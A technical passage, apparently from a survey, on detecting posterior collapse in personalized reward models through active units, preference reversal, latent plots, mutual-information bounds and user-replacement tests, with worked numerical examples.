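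The KL term is least useful when $\beta$ is 0, as in the UltraFeedback-P experiments of Poddar and colleagues. The encoder's output can then be far from the prior simply because it started there, even if the encoder has learned nothing about users.

### Active units

Active units compare users with each other. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced the measure. In the notation of preference models, the activity of dimension $j$ is

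$$A_j = \mathrm{Var}_u\big[\mu_j(D_u)\big],$$

the variance of the inferred mean across users, and the dimension is active if $A_j$ exceeds a threshold. Burda and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01. Kim and Kim use 0.005 and report the active share of their 1,024 dimensions, so 0% signals collapse.

Here is an invented encoder with three dimensions and four users, two who prefer cats and two who prefer dogs:

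| Dimension | Mean, cat 1 | Mean, cat 2 | Mean, dog 1 | Mean, dog 2 | $\sigma$ for all | $A_j$ | $\mathrm{KL}_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.10 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.5 | 0.915 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 1.0 | 0.0064 | 0.003 |

Dimension 2 has the largest KL but is nearly the same for every user, so it is correctly not counted as an active unit. Dimension 1 is active at both thresholds, but it doesn't separate cat people from dog people. It might reflect the wording of the sentences each user compared. Only dimension 3 varies with the users' taste. It is active at Kim and Kim's threshold but not at Burda and colleagues', so the encoder has two active units out of three by the first convention and one by the second.

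Burda and colleagues justified their threshold by observing that the values of $A_j$ formed two widely separated groups in every model they examined, and that removing the inactive dimensions changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats. Clapham and colleagues later checked the rule on 180 image autoencoders. In the 96 whose dimensions split into a collapsed group and an informative one, the 0.01 rule disagreed with an entropy-based test, calibrated for each model, on only 52 of about 5,900 dimensions. The gap between the groups was so wide that almost any threshold inside it classified the dimensions the same way.

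Those reasons are weaker for a reward model. A change of 0.06 nats is negligible for an image model with a loss of about 87 nats per image. On Pets, however, knowing the user can lower the loss by at most 0.12 nats per comparison, so 0.06 nats would be half of the possible gain. There also isn't always a clear gap between active and inactive dimensions. In *All-Atom GPCR-Ligand Dynamics Simulation via a Residual Latent Flow Mode* (2026), an autoencoder for the motion of molecules had 80.6% of its latent dimensions active at a threshold of 0.01 and 36.0% at 0.05, after subtracting the variation that came from its prior. A report of active units should therefore include the threshold, and preferably a histogram of $A_j$.

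Counting active units can miss small groups of users. If a share $p$ of users has a mean that differs by $m$ from everyone else's, the variance of the means is $p(1-p)m^2$. For one user in a hundred and a difference of 1, that is 0.0099, just below the standard threshold, so the encoder could distinguish this minority and still have no active units.

The count can also miss a difference spread thinly over many dimensions. Suppose two equally common types have means of +0.05 and −0.05 in each of 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1. Every $A_j$ is 0.0025, so the share of active units is 0% at either threshold. Yet the two means are 3.2 standard deviations apart in the full space, and a single random draw of the latent is enough to identify the type about 95% of the time. The total KL, 1.28 nats, would show that the encoder's output differs from the prior. A count of zero is therefore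 more convincing when the KL is also near zero. Kim and Kim had this support, since the encoder's output also drifted to the prior.

The threshold also assumes a fixed scale for the latent, as Clapham and colleagues stress. If every mean and standard deviation is divided by ten and the scorer's weights on the latent are multiplied by ten, the predictions stay the same, but each $A_j$ falls by a factor of 100. Dimension 1 in the table would drop from 0.915 to 0.009 and count as inactive. The KL term normally discourages such shrinking, but not at $\beta = 0$, so a healthy model could then fail the test and a collapsed one could pass.

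### Reversing a user's choices

Active units can't distinguish variation due to a user's choices from variation due to the texts the user was shown. Kim and Kim's preference-reversal test can, because it changes only the choices:

1. Run a user's labeled pairs through the encoder and record the mean and the log-variance.
2. Swap the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, which creates a fictitious user with the opposite choices on the same texts.
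3. Run the swapped pairs through the encoder and measure the root-mean-square difference between the two means, and between the two log-variances.

The contrast between the two Llama models on Pets comes from this test, which Kim and Kim repeated throughout training. The 3B model's two means started similar and moved apart until they were nearly opposite, while its log-variances stayed about equal. For the 8B model, the difference between the means and the difference between the log-variances both converged to zero.

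The mirror image makes sense for Pets. If a user's history consists of cat-against-dog pairs, reversing it turns a cat person into a dog person. The KL term is lowest when the average mean is zero, so two equally common types end up with means on opposite sides of zero. Reversed choices are also as informative as the originals, so reversing them should not change the variance.

When the groups are unequal in size, a healthy encoder's two means need not be exact negatives of each other. If 90% of users are cat people and the means are 2 apart, the average KL penalty is lowest with the means at 0.2 for cat people and −1.8 for everyone else. The important check is whether the mean moves by a useful amount compared with $\sigma$.

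The reversal test needs neither type labels nor a population of users, and a result of zero is strong evidence that the encoder ignores the user's choices. A large difference is harder to interpret, because the reversed user may not resemble any real user. In Poddar and colleagues' two-type UltraFeedback data, the two types disagree on every pair, so reversing a helpfulness user's choices gives exactly the choices of an honesty user. But in a dataset where users agree on many pairs, the reversed user prefers responses that everyone else dislikes. An encoder could give this unusual user a very different latent and still give all real users the same one. Reversing only the choices on which users disagree would be more informative.

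Some models are trained to pass this test. Kim and Kim's own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), adds a loss term that rewards opposite means and equal log-variances, so finding the mirror image in SPL isn't independent evidence that the method works.

### Plots and type classifiers

Papers often plot the latents in two dimensions, with one point per user, colored by type. Poddar and colleagues used t-SNE, which tries to keep neighboring points together, and found separate clusters for their two UltraFeedback types with GPT-2. Kim and Kim plotted VPL's latents with t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, and found separate types on Pets but a single cloud on both versions of UltraFeedback. The cloud was a useful warning on the two-type version, because active units looked healthy there at some settings.

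Clusters can appear without improving accuracy much. When Kim and Kim gave VPL a more flexible latent distribution, users of the four types gathered in several dense regions, but the 8B model's accuracy was only 58.65%, compared with 57.40% for a user-blind model. SPL's plot separated the types most clearly, and its accuracy was 62.21%.

Both plotting methods adjust to the local spacing of the points. If every latent shrinks a thousandfold, the plot looks much the same, so tiny remaining differences in a collapsed latent can form convincing clusters. Real separation can also disappear. Suppose two types differ by 2 in one dimension, and each of the 1,024 dimensions also has a variance of 0.1 unrelated to type. The squared distance between two users of the same type averages about 205 and typically varies by about 9. A difference in type adds only 4, so a user's nearest neighbors are a poor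 guide to type, and the plot would probably show one cloud even though a classifier using the right dimension would make almost no errors.

Training a classifier to predict each user's type from the latent is a better test than a plot. The developer fits a simple model, often logistic regression, and measures its accuracy on users left out of the fitting. Accuracy at chance suggests that the latent has lost the type, at least in any form this classifier can detect. The main obstacle is that only simulated users have known types. For real people, a developer would have to substitute something like a stated preference or the answer to a held-out question.

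A classifier can do better than chance even on latent dimensions that have collapsed. Clapham and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions on images of simple shapes, and 118 of the dimensions collapsed by the usual criteria. From the means of those 118 alone, a classifier identified the shape 53.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The means varied only slightly, but that variation carried information about the shape. When they classified random draws of the latent instead of the means, accuracy from collapsed dimensions fell to chance in every case.

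Dimension 3 in the table shows why. A classifier that reads the means can separate cat people from dog people perfectly. But a random draw has a standard deviation of 1, and the sign of one draw matches the user's type only 53% of the time. VPL's scorer learns from such draws, so responding to differences that small would help it little. Classifying both the means and the draws distinguishes a signal the scorer can use from a trace that is detectable only in the means. This distinction may matter a lot for VPL, because Clapham and colleagues attribute the traces to surplus dimensions, and 1,024 dimensions is a large surplus for two or four types of user.

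A classifier can also predict a user's type from the topic of the questions alone. If helpfulness users mostly answered coding questions and honesty users mostly answered medical ones, it could succeed even if the representation contained no information about their choices. Giving all types the same pairs prevents this.

### Representations that differ by construction

These measurements were designed for encoders, and they mean little for other user representations. A model with identity vectors usually starts each user's vector at different random values. If the scorer ignores the vectors, they receive no training signal and stay different. With a starting standard deviation of 0.2, each dimension has a variance of 0.04 and counts as active before training. A plot of the vectors or a count of active units would then reflect only the random initialization. Profile text has the same problem,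 because users' profiles differ whether or not the model uses them.

For weights on shared rewards, the reversal test would require fitting new weights to the reversed choices. Swapping the responses changes the sign of every reward gap. If the weights can take any sign, as in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, the best-fitting weights therefore change sign too, provided that any penalty treats positive and negative weights alike. This would happen even if the shared rewards were random functions of the text. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so they can't change sign even when the model takes the user into account.

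### Active units against accuracy

Kim and Kim's tables make it possible to check whether more active units go with better personalization. The last column below subtracts the accuracy of a user-blind model with the same language model and data:

| Data and model | Method | Active units | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | VPL, $\beta = 3\times10^{-6}$ | 88% | 62.37% | +0.12 |
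| Two types, 8B | VPL, $\beta = 3\times10^{-6}$ | 91% | 62.66% | +0.07 |
| Two types, 8B | VPL, $\beta = 3\times10^{-5}$ | 91% | 62.54% | −0.05 |
| Two types, 8B | SPL, $\beta = 3\times10^{-5}$ | 90% | 63.43% | +0.84 |
| Four types, 3B | VPL with the reversal loss | 46% | 57.56% | +0.49 |
| Four types, 8B | VPL with a more flexible latent | 11% | 59.10% | +1.70 |
| Four types, 3B | SPL, $\beta = 3\times10^{-6}$ | 82% | 61.56% | +4.49 |

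On the two-type data with the 8B model, SPL had slightly fewer active units than VPL at the same $\beta$ and did better. A model with only 11% active units gained more than any two-type model. (The flexible latent in that row is Kim and Kim's version for preference data, not the one in the plot above.) Comparisons between datasets are rough because the four-type data may offer more to gain, but the VPL rows alone show that a high count of active units doesn't guarantee better predictions.

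A count of zero active units was more reliable. In every setting with no active units for which Kim and Kim report a user-blind baseline on the same data, accuracy was 0.04 to 0.53 points below that baseline. The measure is a reasonable way to detect a dead encoder, but a nonzero count does not show that the encoder works.

In a test with 25% of the four-type labels flipped, Kim and Kim removed the component of SPL's scorer that lets the latent rescale and shift each response's embedding. With the 3B model, accuracy fell from 61.41% to 58.08%, while active units hardly changed, going from 82.62% to 80.37%. Kim and Kim give no spread over seeds for this test, but the drop in accuracy is far larger than the variation in their other SPL results. The encoder's output still varied between users about as much as before, and the drop in accuracy came from a change in how the scorer used it.

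## Mutual information between user and prediction

Mutual information can measure, on a single scale, how much information about the user remains at each stage from the user's past choices to the model's predictions. Measurements on the encoder's output can't show whether the scorer uses that output.

The mutual information between two variables is how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. For a variable with two possible values, one of which has probability $p$, the uncertainty is the entropy

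$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the outcome is certain.

Suppose a cat person and a dog person use a model equally often. Given a choice between a cat sentence and a dog sentence, the model assigns the cat sentence a probability of 0.9 for the cat person and 0.1 for the dog person. An observer who doesn't know which of them is using the model has 1 bit of uncertainty about the user. The observer then sees one choice, drawn at random with the model's probabilities for that user. If it is the cat sentence, the chance that the user is the cat person rises from 50% to 90%, and the uncertainty falls to $h(0.9) \approx 0.47$ bits. The uncertainty falls by the same amount if it is the dog sentence. The mutual information between user and predicted choice is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

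If the model had predicted 0.9 for both people, the predicted choice would not depend on the user, so the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. By the strict definition, then, a model has collapsed exactly when the mutual information between user and predicted choice is zero on every pair.

### Three quantities with similar names

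Let $U$ be the user's identity, $D$ the labeled pairs that the encoder receives, $Z$ the latent, and $C$ the model's predicted choice on a given test pair. It is easy to confuse three quantities:

- $I(D;Z)$, between the user's data and the latent, measures how much the encoder's output depends on its input.
- $I(U;Z)$, between the user's identity and the latent, measures how well the latent identifies the user.
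- $I(U;C)$, between the user's identity and the predicted choice, measures how much the prediction depends on the user.

$I(D;Z)$, $I(U;Z)$ and $I(U;C)$ can differ widely. Suppose two users have each labeled the same eight sets of pairs, and the encoder receives one user's labels for one set, both chosen at random. If the latent records which set it was but none of the choices, $I(D;Z)$ is 3 bits and $I(U;Z)$ is zero. If the latent also records the user's choices, and the two users always choose differently, $I(D;Z)$ rises to 4 bits and $I(U;Z)$ to 1 bit. $I(U;C)$ may still be zero, because the scorer may ignore the latent.

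When every user has a single fixed history, $I(D;Z)$ and $I(U;Z)$ are equal, because the user's identity determines the data. This is usually the case with real people, and it makes $I(U;Z)$ harder to interpret, because the topics of a user's questions may be enough to identify the user.

### From the KL term to the predicted choice

If the scorer learns about the user only through the latent, the three quantities and the average KL term form a chain:

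$$I(U;C) \;\le\; I(U;Z) \;\le\; I(D;Z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z))\big].$$

The inequality between $I(U;C)$ and $I(U;Z)$ holds because processing cannot add information. There are two ways to break down what the latent and the choice together reveal about the user:

$$I(U;Z) + I(U;C\mid Z) \;=\; I(U;C) + I(U;Z\mid C).$$

Once the latent is known, the predicted choice adds no information about the user, so $I(U;C\mid Z)$ is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so $I(U;C)$ cannot exceed $I(U;Z)$. The same argument applied to the user, the data and the latent gives $I(U;Z) \le I(D;Z)$.

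The remaining step comes from Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*. Let $q(z)$ be the average of the encoder's distributions over all users' data. For any latent,

$$\log\frac{q(z\mid D)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z\mid D)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)},$$

and averaging both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(D;Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

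The average KL term therefore equals the mutual information between user and encoding plus the mismatch between the average encoding and the prior. The encoder described earlier returns the same narrow distribution for every user, so this information is zero and all 1,850 nats come from the mismatch.

Hoffman and Johnson measured both parts in autoencoders trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits:

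| Latent dimensions | Average KL (nats) | Information (nats) | Mismatch (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

Going from 2 to 20 dimensions raised the KL by about 13 nats, but the mutual information by only 3.5. The mutual information couldn't have risen much further, because identifying one image out of 60,000 takes only $\ln 60{,}000 \approx 11.0$ nats. Similarly, for a reward model with $N$ equally common users, $I(U;Z)$ is at most $\ln N$.

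A value near zero anywhere in the chain proves collapse, because everything to its left is at least as small. For example, an average KL of 0.001 nats limits the information in a predicted choice to 0.0014 bits. A large value leaves the quantities to its left undetermined. One predicted choice can carry at most 1 bit, so a KL of several hundred nats is compatible with any amount of personalization, including none.

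### Two conditions on the chain

The chain assumes that the encoder infers the latent from pairs independent of the test pair. For example, suppose the encoder receives one cat-against-dog pair, in random order, and the latent records only whether the user picked the response shown first. Cat people and dog people both pick the first response half the time, so $I(U;Z)$ is zero. If the developer tests the model on that same pair in the same order, the scorer can choose the response in the recorded position and be right for every user. $I(U;C)$ is then 1 bit, although the model has learned nothing that would help on a new pair.

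The objective that Kim and Kim give for VPL doesn't rule out this shortcut, because it draws the encoder's pairs and the scored pairs from the same set of a user's choices. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) infer a latent from a few examples of a user's preferred answers and use it to adjust a language model's weights. They avoid the shortcut by splitting each user's training examples into a support set, which the encoder receives, and a separate query set, on which they compute the loss. They also penalize the average KL because it is an upper bound on $I(D;Z)$, which is the last bound in the chain.

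Separate sets don't guarantee independence, because the topic of a test pair may still depend on the user. A developer can remove this dependence by using the same list of test pairs for every user and having the model predict each user's choice on every pair. This requires no new labels, because $I(U;C)$ is computed from the model's predictions, not the users' actual choices.

The chain also assumes that the model samples its latent, as it does in training. If the finished model uses the mean instead, a scorer that is very sensitive to tiny differences between means could give users opposite predictions even though the KL is almost zero. Such a scorer is unlikely after training on noisy samples, but it's safer to compute $I(U;C)$ with the same kind of latent the finished model will use.

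### The exact value for a binary choice

$I(U;C)$ is the quantity that matters most for collapse, and it is also the easiest to compute. Let $p_u$ be the model's probability that user $u$ prefers $y_1$ on a given pair, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_u$ over users. Then

$$I(U;C) = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} h(p_u),$$

the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy. The model already outputs every $p_u$, so this is exact for the $N$ users in the calculation.

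*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the same formula to decide which question a learning system should ask next. The system considers many possible parameter settings, and the best question is one where the average prediction is uncertain but each setting gives a confident answer, so the settings disagree. Entropy can be hard to compute for parameters with many dimensions, but it is simple for a yes-or-no answer. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the formula to a person's weights on several objectives, which resemble the user weights on shared rewards in LoRe. To test for collapse, a developer replaces the possible parameter settings with the real users.

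With two equally common users, the formula gives:

| Predictions for the two users | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | $I(U;C)$ | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 bits | No |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.732 | 0.526 | 0.206 bits | Yes |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 bits | No |
| 0.62 and 0.58 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.001 bits | Yes |

The model's predictions for users at 0.62 and 0.58 are nearly the same, so the mutual information is close to zero. In the two middle rows, the mutual information is about 30 times higher for users at 0.99 and 0.60, who get the same winner, than for users at 0.55 and 0.45, who get different winners. Mutual information measures how far apart the probabilities are, so a developer who cares about which response wins should also count how often the winner changes between users.

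Small groups can also be hard to detect from the mutual information. If $p_u$ is 0.9 for 99% of users and 0.1 for the other 1%, the mutual information is 0.025 bits. It is the same for two equally large groups at 0.785 and 0.615, even though the model then predicts the same winner for every user. A histogram of $p_u$ would distinguish the two populations.

For a model with random latents, $p_u$ should be the average prediction over many draws from that user's latent distribution. Computing the entropy separately for each draw would measure the mutual information between latent and choice, which can be large even in a collapsed model. Suppose the encoder returns the prior for everyone, and the scorer predicts 0.9 when the latent is positive and 0.1 when it is negative. The mutual information between latent and choice is then 0.53 bits, but every user's average prediction is 0.5, so $I(U;C)$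 is zero.

Too few draws can also inflate the estimate of $I(U;C)$. In this collapsed model, chance differences between the users' averages would produce an estimate of about 0.05 bits with 10 independent draws per user, and about 0.0005 bits with 1,000. A simple fix is to use the same random numbers for every user. Then, if the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, all users get identical latents and the estimate is exactly zero.

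### Averaging over pairs

A developer would compute the mutual information for each test pair, then average it over all pairs and separately over disputed pairs. On Pets, where users disagree on one comparison in six, a perfect model of two equally common user types averages 1 bit on disputed pairs but 0.17 bits overall. If users disagreed on 2% of pairs, an equally good model would average 0.02 bits overall, which someone could easily mistake for collapse.

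A developer can identify disputed pairs only when more than one person has judged the same pair, and many datasets have only one judgment per pair. With those datasets, the developer can look at the pairs with the highest mutual information. In a collapsed model, even these pairs have values near zero, while a model that personalizes only a few comparisons has a small group of pairs with high values.

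Pairs on which everyone agrees provide another check. For a good model, mutual information between user and prediction should be low on these pairs, because there is no difference in taste to predict. If it is about as high as on disputed pairs, the predictions probably vary with something other than taste, such as the order of the responses.

### Estimating the information in a latent

Computing $I(D;Z)$ or $I(U;Z)$ is harder because it requires the density of the average encoding $q(z)$, which is a mixture of all the users' distributions. With a fixed list of users and one history for each, a developer can calculate it by adding up all $N$ densities at each sampled latent. Hoffman and Johnson did this for their 60,000 images. Most papers instead use only the items in one training batch, which takes less computation but can be misleading.

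Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show how to bound the information from such a batch when the encoder's density is known, as it is in VPL. Take $K$ users and draw one latent $z_i$ from each. For each latent, divide its density under its own user's distribution by its average density under all $K$ distributions:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{q(z_i\mid D_i)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} q(z_i\mid D_j)}.$$

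This contrastive bound is high when the latents are easy to match to their users. On average, it doesn't exceed the true mutual information. It also can't exceed $\log K$, because the sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the ratio is never more than $K$. A batch of 32 users therefore has a ceiling of 3.5 nats (5 bits), however much information the latent contains. Partly for this reason, Lygerakis and Rueckert (2023), in *CR-VAE*, chose batches of 256 images, which have a ceiling of 8 bits, compared with 5.6 bits for a batch of 50.

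Leaving a latent's own user out of the denominator turns the estimate into an upper bound. If the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, the upper and lower bounds are both zero, so together they can confirm that the encoder has collapsed. But if users' distributions are far apart, the upper bound can reach hundreds of nats while the lower bound stays at $\log K$.

A different lower bound wouldn't solve this. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that if a method takes $N \ge 50$ samples and returns a number that is below the true information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution, that number will almost always be at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats. Certifying 20 nats therefore takes at least 1,800 samples, and certifying 50 nats takes about 6 billion. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*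 (2019) states the general result that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information.

The reason is that an event with a probability of $1/N$ has at least a 25% chance of never occurring in $N$ samples, yet it can greatly change the true value. A method that is safe for every distribution has to allow for events missing from the sample. MINE is a popular method that trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in its inventors' proof that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. Poole and colleagues add that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

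None of this makes collapse much harder to detect. The theorem limits how much information a developer can certify in the latent, but even a large amount there wouldn't show that the predictions depend on the user. $I(U;Z)$ is often at its maximum for trivial reasons. For example, an untrained encoder with a very small variance gives every distinct history its own latent, so with one history per user, $I(U;Z)$ is already the full $\ln N$ nats.

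### How autoencoder papers use the measure

Autoencoder papers usually report the mutual information between input and latent alongside the KL term and the number of active units. He et al. also used it to decide when to stop their extra encoder updates. They measured it on validation data after every epoch and returned to normal training when it stopped rising, usually within five epochs. A standard model whose KL weight they raised gradually later collapsed. Early in its training, the KL term grew while the mutual information stayed small, so someone watching only the KL term would have thought the latent was in use.

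Mutual information can also correct a misleading count of active units. Menon and colleagues report a text autoencoder in which 7 of the 32 latent dimensions were active, but the mutual information was 0.0 nats and the KL divergence was only 0.22.

Large values in these papers need more caution. On Omniglot, a set of images of handwritten characters, He and colleagues trained models with KL weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average KL terms were 69.6, 44.9 and 25.4 nats, but the reported information was always between 3.89 and 3.93. These values are close to 3.91, the natural logarithm of 50, and Menon and colleagues, who followed the same protocol, give a batch size of 50. The estimate had probably reached its ceiling, though the three models may well have differed in how much information their latents held. Both papers describe this estimate as an upper bound on the information. However,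 if it includes each latent's own item in the average, it is the contrastive lower bound, which fits the numbers better.

Lygerakis and Rueckert write that the literature has no direct measure of posterior collapse, so researchers must rely on indirect ones. Collapse is easier to measure directly in reward models because a comparison has only two possible outcomes, while an image or a sentence has far too many possible values to list all the decoder's predictions.

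### Information about the wrong thing

Mutual information is high whenever predictions depend on the user, even in the wrong way. Suppose the model from the first example swaps its two users, predicting 0.1 for the cat person and 0.9 for the dog person. Then $I(U;C)$ is still 0.53 bits, because the formula doesn't involve the users' actual choices. A wrong-user control can catch this mistake. High mutual information is even weaker evidence that the model has learned users' preferences when the training objective maximizes it, as some remedies for collapse do.

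More information in the latent doesn't guarantee better predictions either. He and colleagues trained a model on texts from Yahoo with a KL weight of 0.2. Its latent held 3.3 nats of information, but its test loss was 332.2 nats per text, compared with 328.0 for an ordinary language model with no latent.

The held-out gain in log-likelihood shows whether knowing the user helps. For each held-out comparison, take the log-probability that the personalized model gave to the response the user actually chose, subtract the log-probability from a prediction that doesn't use the user, and average the differences. On a single pair, let $\pi_u$ be the true probability that user $u$ prefers $y_1$, $\bar\pi$ its average over users, and $b$ the prediction without the user. With $Y$ as the user's actual choice, the expected gain is

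$$G = I(U;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,b) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_u D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_u\,\|\,p_u).$$

The first term, $I(U;Y)$, is the information that real users' identities provide about their choices. It is the most that personalization could add to a perfect baseline. The middle term is the baseline's error, and the last term is the personalized model's error. If the personalized model's error is large enough, the gain is negative.

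A poor baseline inflates the gain. Suppose everyone prefers $y_1$ with a probability of 0.9, a badly trained user-blind model predicts 0.7, and a collapsed personalized model predicts 0.9 for all users. The gain is 0.17 bits, none of which comes from knowing the user. McAllester and Stratos discuss the same problem in general terms. They propose estimating mutual information as the difference between the loss without the second variable and the loss with it. Each loss is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

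A good first baseline is therefore the model's own average prediction, $\bar p$. A collapsed model then has a gain of exactly zero, since $p_u = \bar p$ for everyone. The table compares the two measures for a cat person who picks the cat sentence 90% of the time and a dog person who picks it 10% of the time:

| Model's predictions (cat person, dog person) | $I(U;C)$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
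| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53 bits | −2.00 bits |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.99 bits | 0.00 bits |

When the predictions match the users' true probabilities, the gain equals the information. Swapping the two users' predictions leaves the information unchanged but produces a loss of 2 bits per comparison. The model in the last row correctly identifies the option each user is more likely to choose, but it is so overconfident that its few wrong predictions cancel the benefit.

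A gain of zero or less therefore doesn't always mean the model has learned its users' preferences incorrectly. The developer can test for overconfidence by dividing all the reward gaps by a constant fitted on separate data. Dividing by about 3.1 turns a predicted probability of 0.999 into 0.9 and restores the full gain of 0.53 bits. No positive constant would raise the gain above zero for the model that mixes up its users.

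## Replacing the user and watching the predictions

A replacement test changes only the user input and keeps the model, the prompt and both responses fixed, so it checks directly for collapse. Unlike measurements on the encoder's output, it covers the scorer, and it also works when the user input is an identity vector or profile text.

If the predictions change, the reason depends on what replaced the user's history. Another person's history differs from the user's in taste, but usually also in topic, length and writing style, and any of these differences can change the predictions.

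### Choosing a replacement

| Replacement | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| No user (blank profile, masked history) | All user data disappears | Does this model depend on having user data? |
| Average user | Differences between users disappear | Do individual differences help, beyond what users share? |
| Random draw from the prior | Noise replaces the latent | Does the inferred latent predict better than noise? |
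| Random other user | Taste, topic and style | Does it matter whose data the model gets? |
| Similar user | Taste, with topic roughly fixed | Does this user's data help more than other data on the same topics? |
| Same user, choices reversed | Only the choices | Does the model use the choices, or only the texts? |

Removing the user is the simplest replacement, but it can give the model an input unlike anything in its training data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the opposite change, adding raw profiles to the input of a standard reward model trained without them, lowers accuracy, so the benchmark omits profiles by default. In both cases, accuracy may change because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what the profile says about the user.

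User data can also improve predictions for reasons unrelated to the user. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict whether a particular evaluator would prefer one response, prefer the other, or stay neutral. Adding examples of the evaluator's past judgments, some with the evaluator's spoken reasoning, raised accuracy by up to 9.9 points. The examples show the evaluator's taste, but also what the task looks like and how people use the neutral option. Using examples from other evaluators instead would keep that general benefit and change only the person.

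An average user can be built by averaging either users' representations or the predictions made for them. Averaging representations is risky because the result may not resemble any real user. If cat people have latents near +1 and dog people near −1, the average is 0, and no user has a latent near 0. Averaging predictions avoids this problem. In a study of recommender systems, Li and colleagues ranked products by their estimated average score and gave every user the same ranking. The top-ten hit rate fell from 6.95% to 1.30% for beauty products and from 3.81% to 1.93% for sports products. The scoring model was therefore using differences between users.

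Reversing a user's choices changes the least text, but it can create a user who resembles nobody. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a personalized reward model, has a way around this. It keeps a reversed history only if at least one user is compatible with it and every compatible user prefers the opposite response on the test pair. If $V_j$ is the set of valid reversed histories for pair $j$, $\hat z_j$ the original prediction and $\hat z_j^{(v)}$ the prediction after reversal $v$, the flip rate for that pair is

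$$\frac{1}{|V_j|}\sum_{v \in V_j} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat z_j^{(v)} \neq \hat z_j\big].$$

The final score is the percentage of predictions that flip, counting only pairs the model originally got right, so every flipped prediction is correct for the reversed user. A collapsed model scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. A model whose predictions changed at random would score 50%, so a flip rate near 50% is weak evidence that the model interpreted the user's choices correctly.

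### What to measure

Let $m_u = r(x,y_1,u) - r(x,y_2,u)$ be the reward margin between two responses for user $u$, and let $v$ be the replacement. Three measurements are useful:

- the flip share, which is the share of pairs where $m_u$ and $m_v$ have opposite signs, so the preferred response changes
- the change in margin, $m_v - m_u$
- the change in accuracy on user $u$'s actual choices when the model gets $v$'s data

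The change in a single response's reward is not on the list because it can be large even in a collapsed model, as it was for the invented users A and B in the first table.

Margins avoid that problem, but equal changes in margin can change the predicted probability by very different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while going from 5 to 6 raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%. Changes in opposite directions also cancel in an average. To measure how sensitive the model is to the user, a developer should average the absolute changes in probability.

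The flip share is easy to understand, but a model that works properly can have a low one. On Pets, a random replacement user from a large population has the other type half the time, and the types disagree on one comparison in six. A perfect model would therefore flip on only 8% of all pairs, but on 50% of the pairs where the types disagree.

Some flips also have nothing to do with the user. In a pilot study for *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), showing the two responses in the opposite order changed the evaluator's verdict in 9.3% of comparisons. If replacing the user flipped a similar share of verdicts, that would be weak evidence that the evaluator was using information about the user. *UXBench Pro* therefore runs every comparison in both orders and averages the results. A model with random latents needs a similar precaution, such as using the same random numbers before and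 after the replacement.

Accuracy measures whether predictions match what the user wanted, but it can hide changes in individual predictions. On 200 pairs that test whether a response recognizes the user's current state, the same evaluator was right 86.5% of the time both with and without the user's profile. Either the profile changed no verdicts, or it corrected as many as it made wrong. The share of verdicts that flipped would distinguish these two cases.

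### Replacing the latent with noise

Kim and Kim used a replacement test to confirm that the reward models they trained with VPL had collapsed. For each of a user's choices, they compared the log-probability under the user's inferred latent $z$ with the log-probability under noise $\epsilon$ drawn from the prior:

$$\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z) - \log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, \epsilon).$$

As mentioned earlier, the difference stayed near zero in the collapsing VPL runs. In healthy runs, such as those with SPL, it stayed positive.

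A difference near zero means that the inferred latent predicts this user's choices no better than noise, but it doesn't prove that the scorer ignores the latent. The scores could change a lot in response to latents that carry no information about taste, making some predictions better and others worse so that the effects cancel on average. The flip share would reveal this, since the preferred responses would change even though the average log-probability did not.

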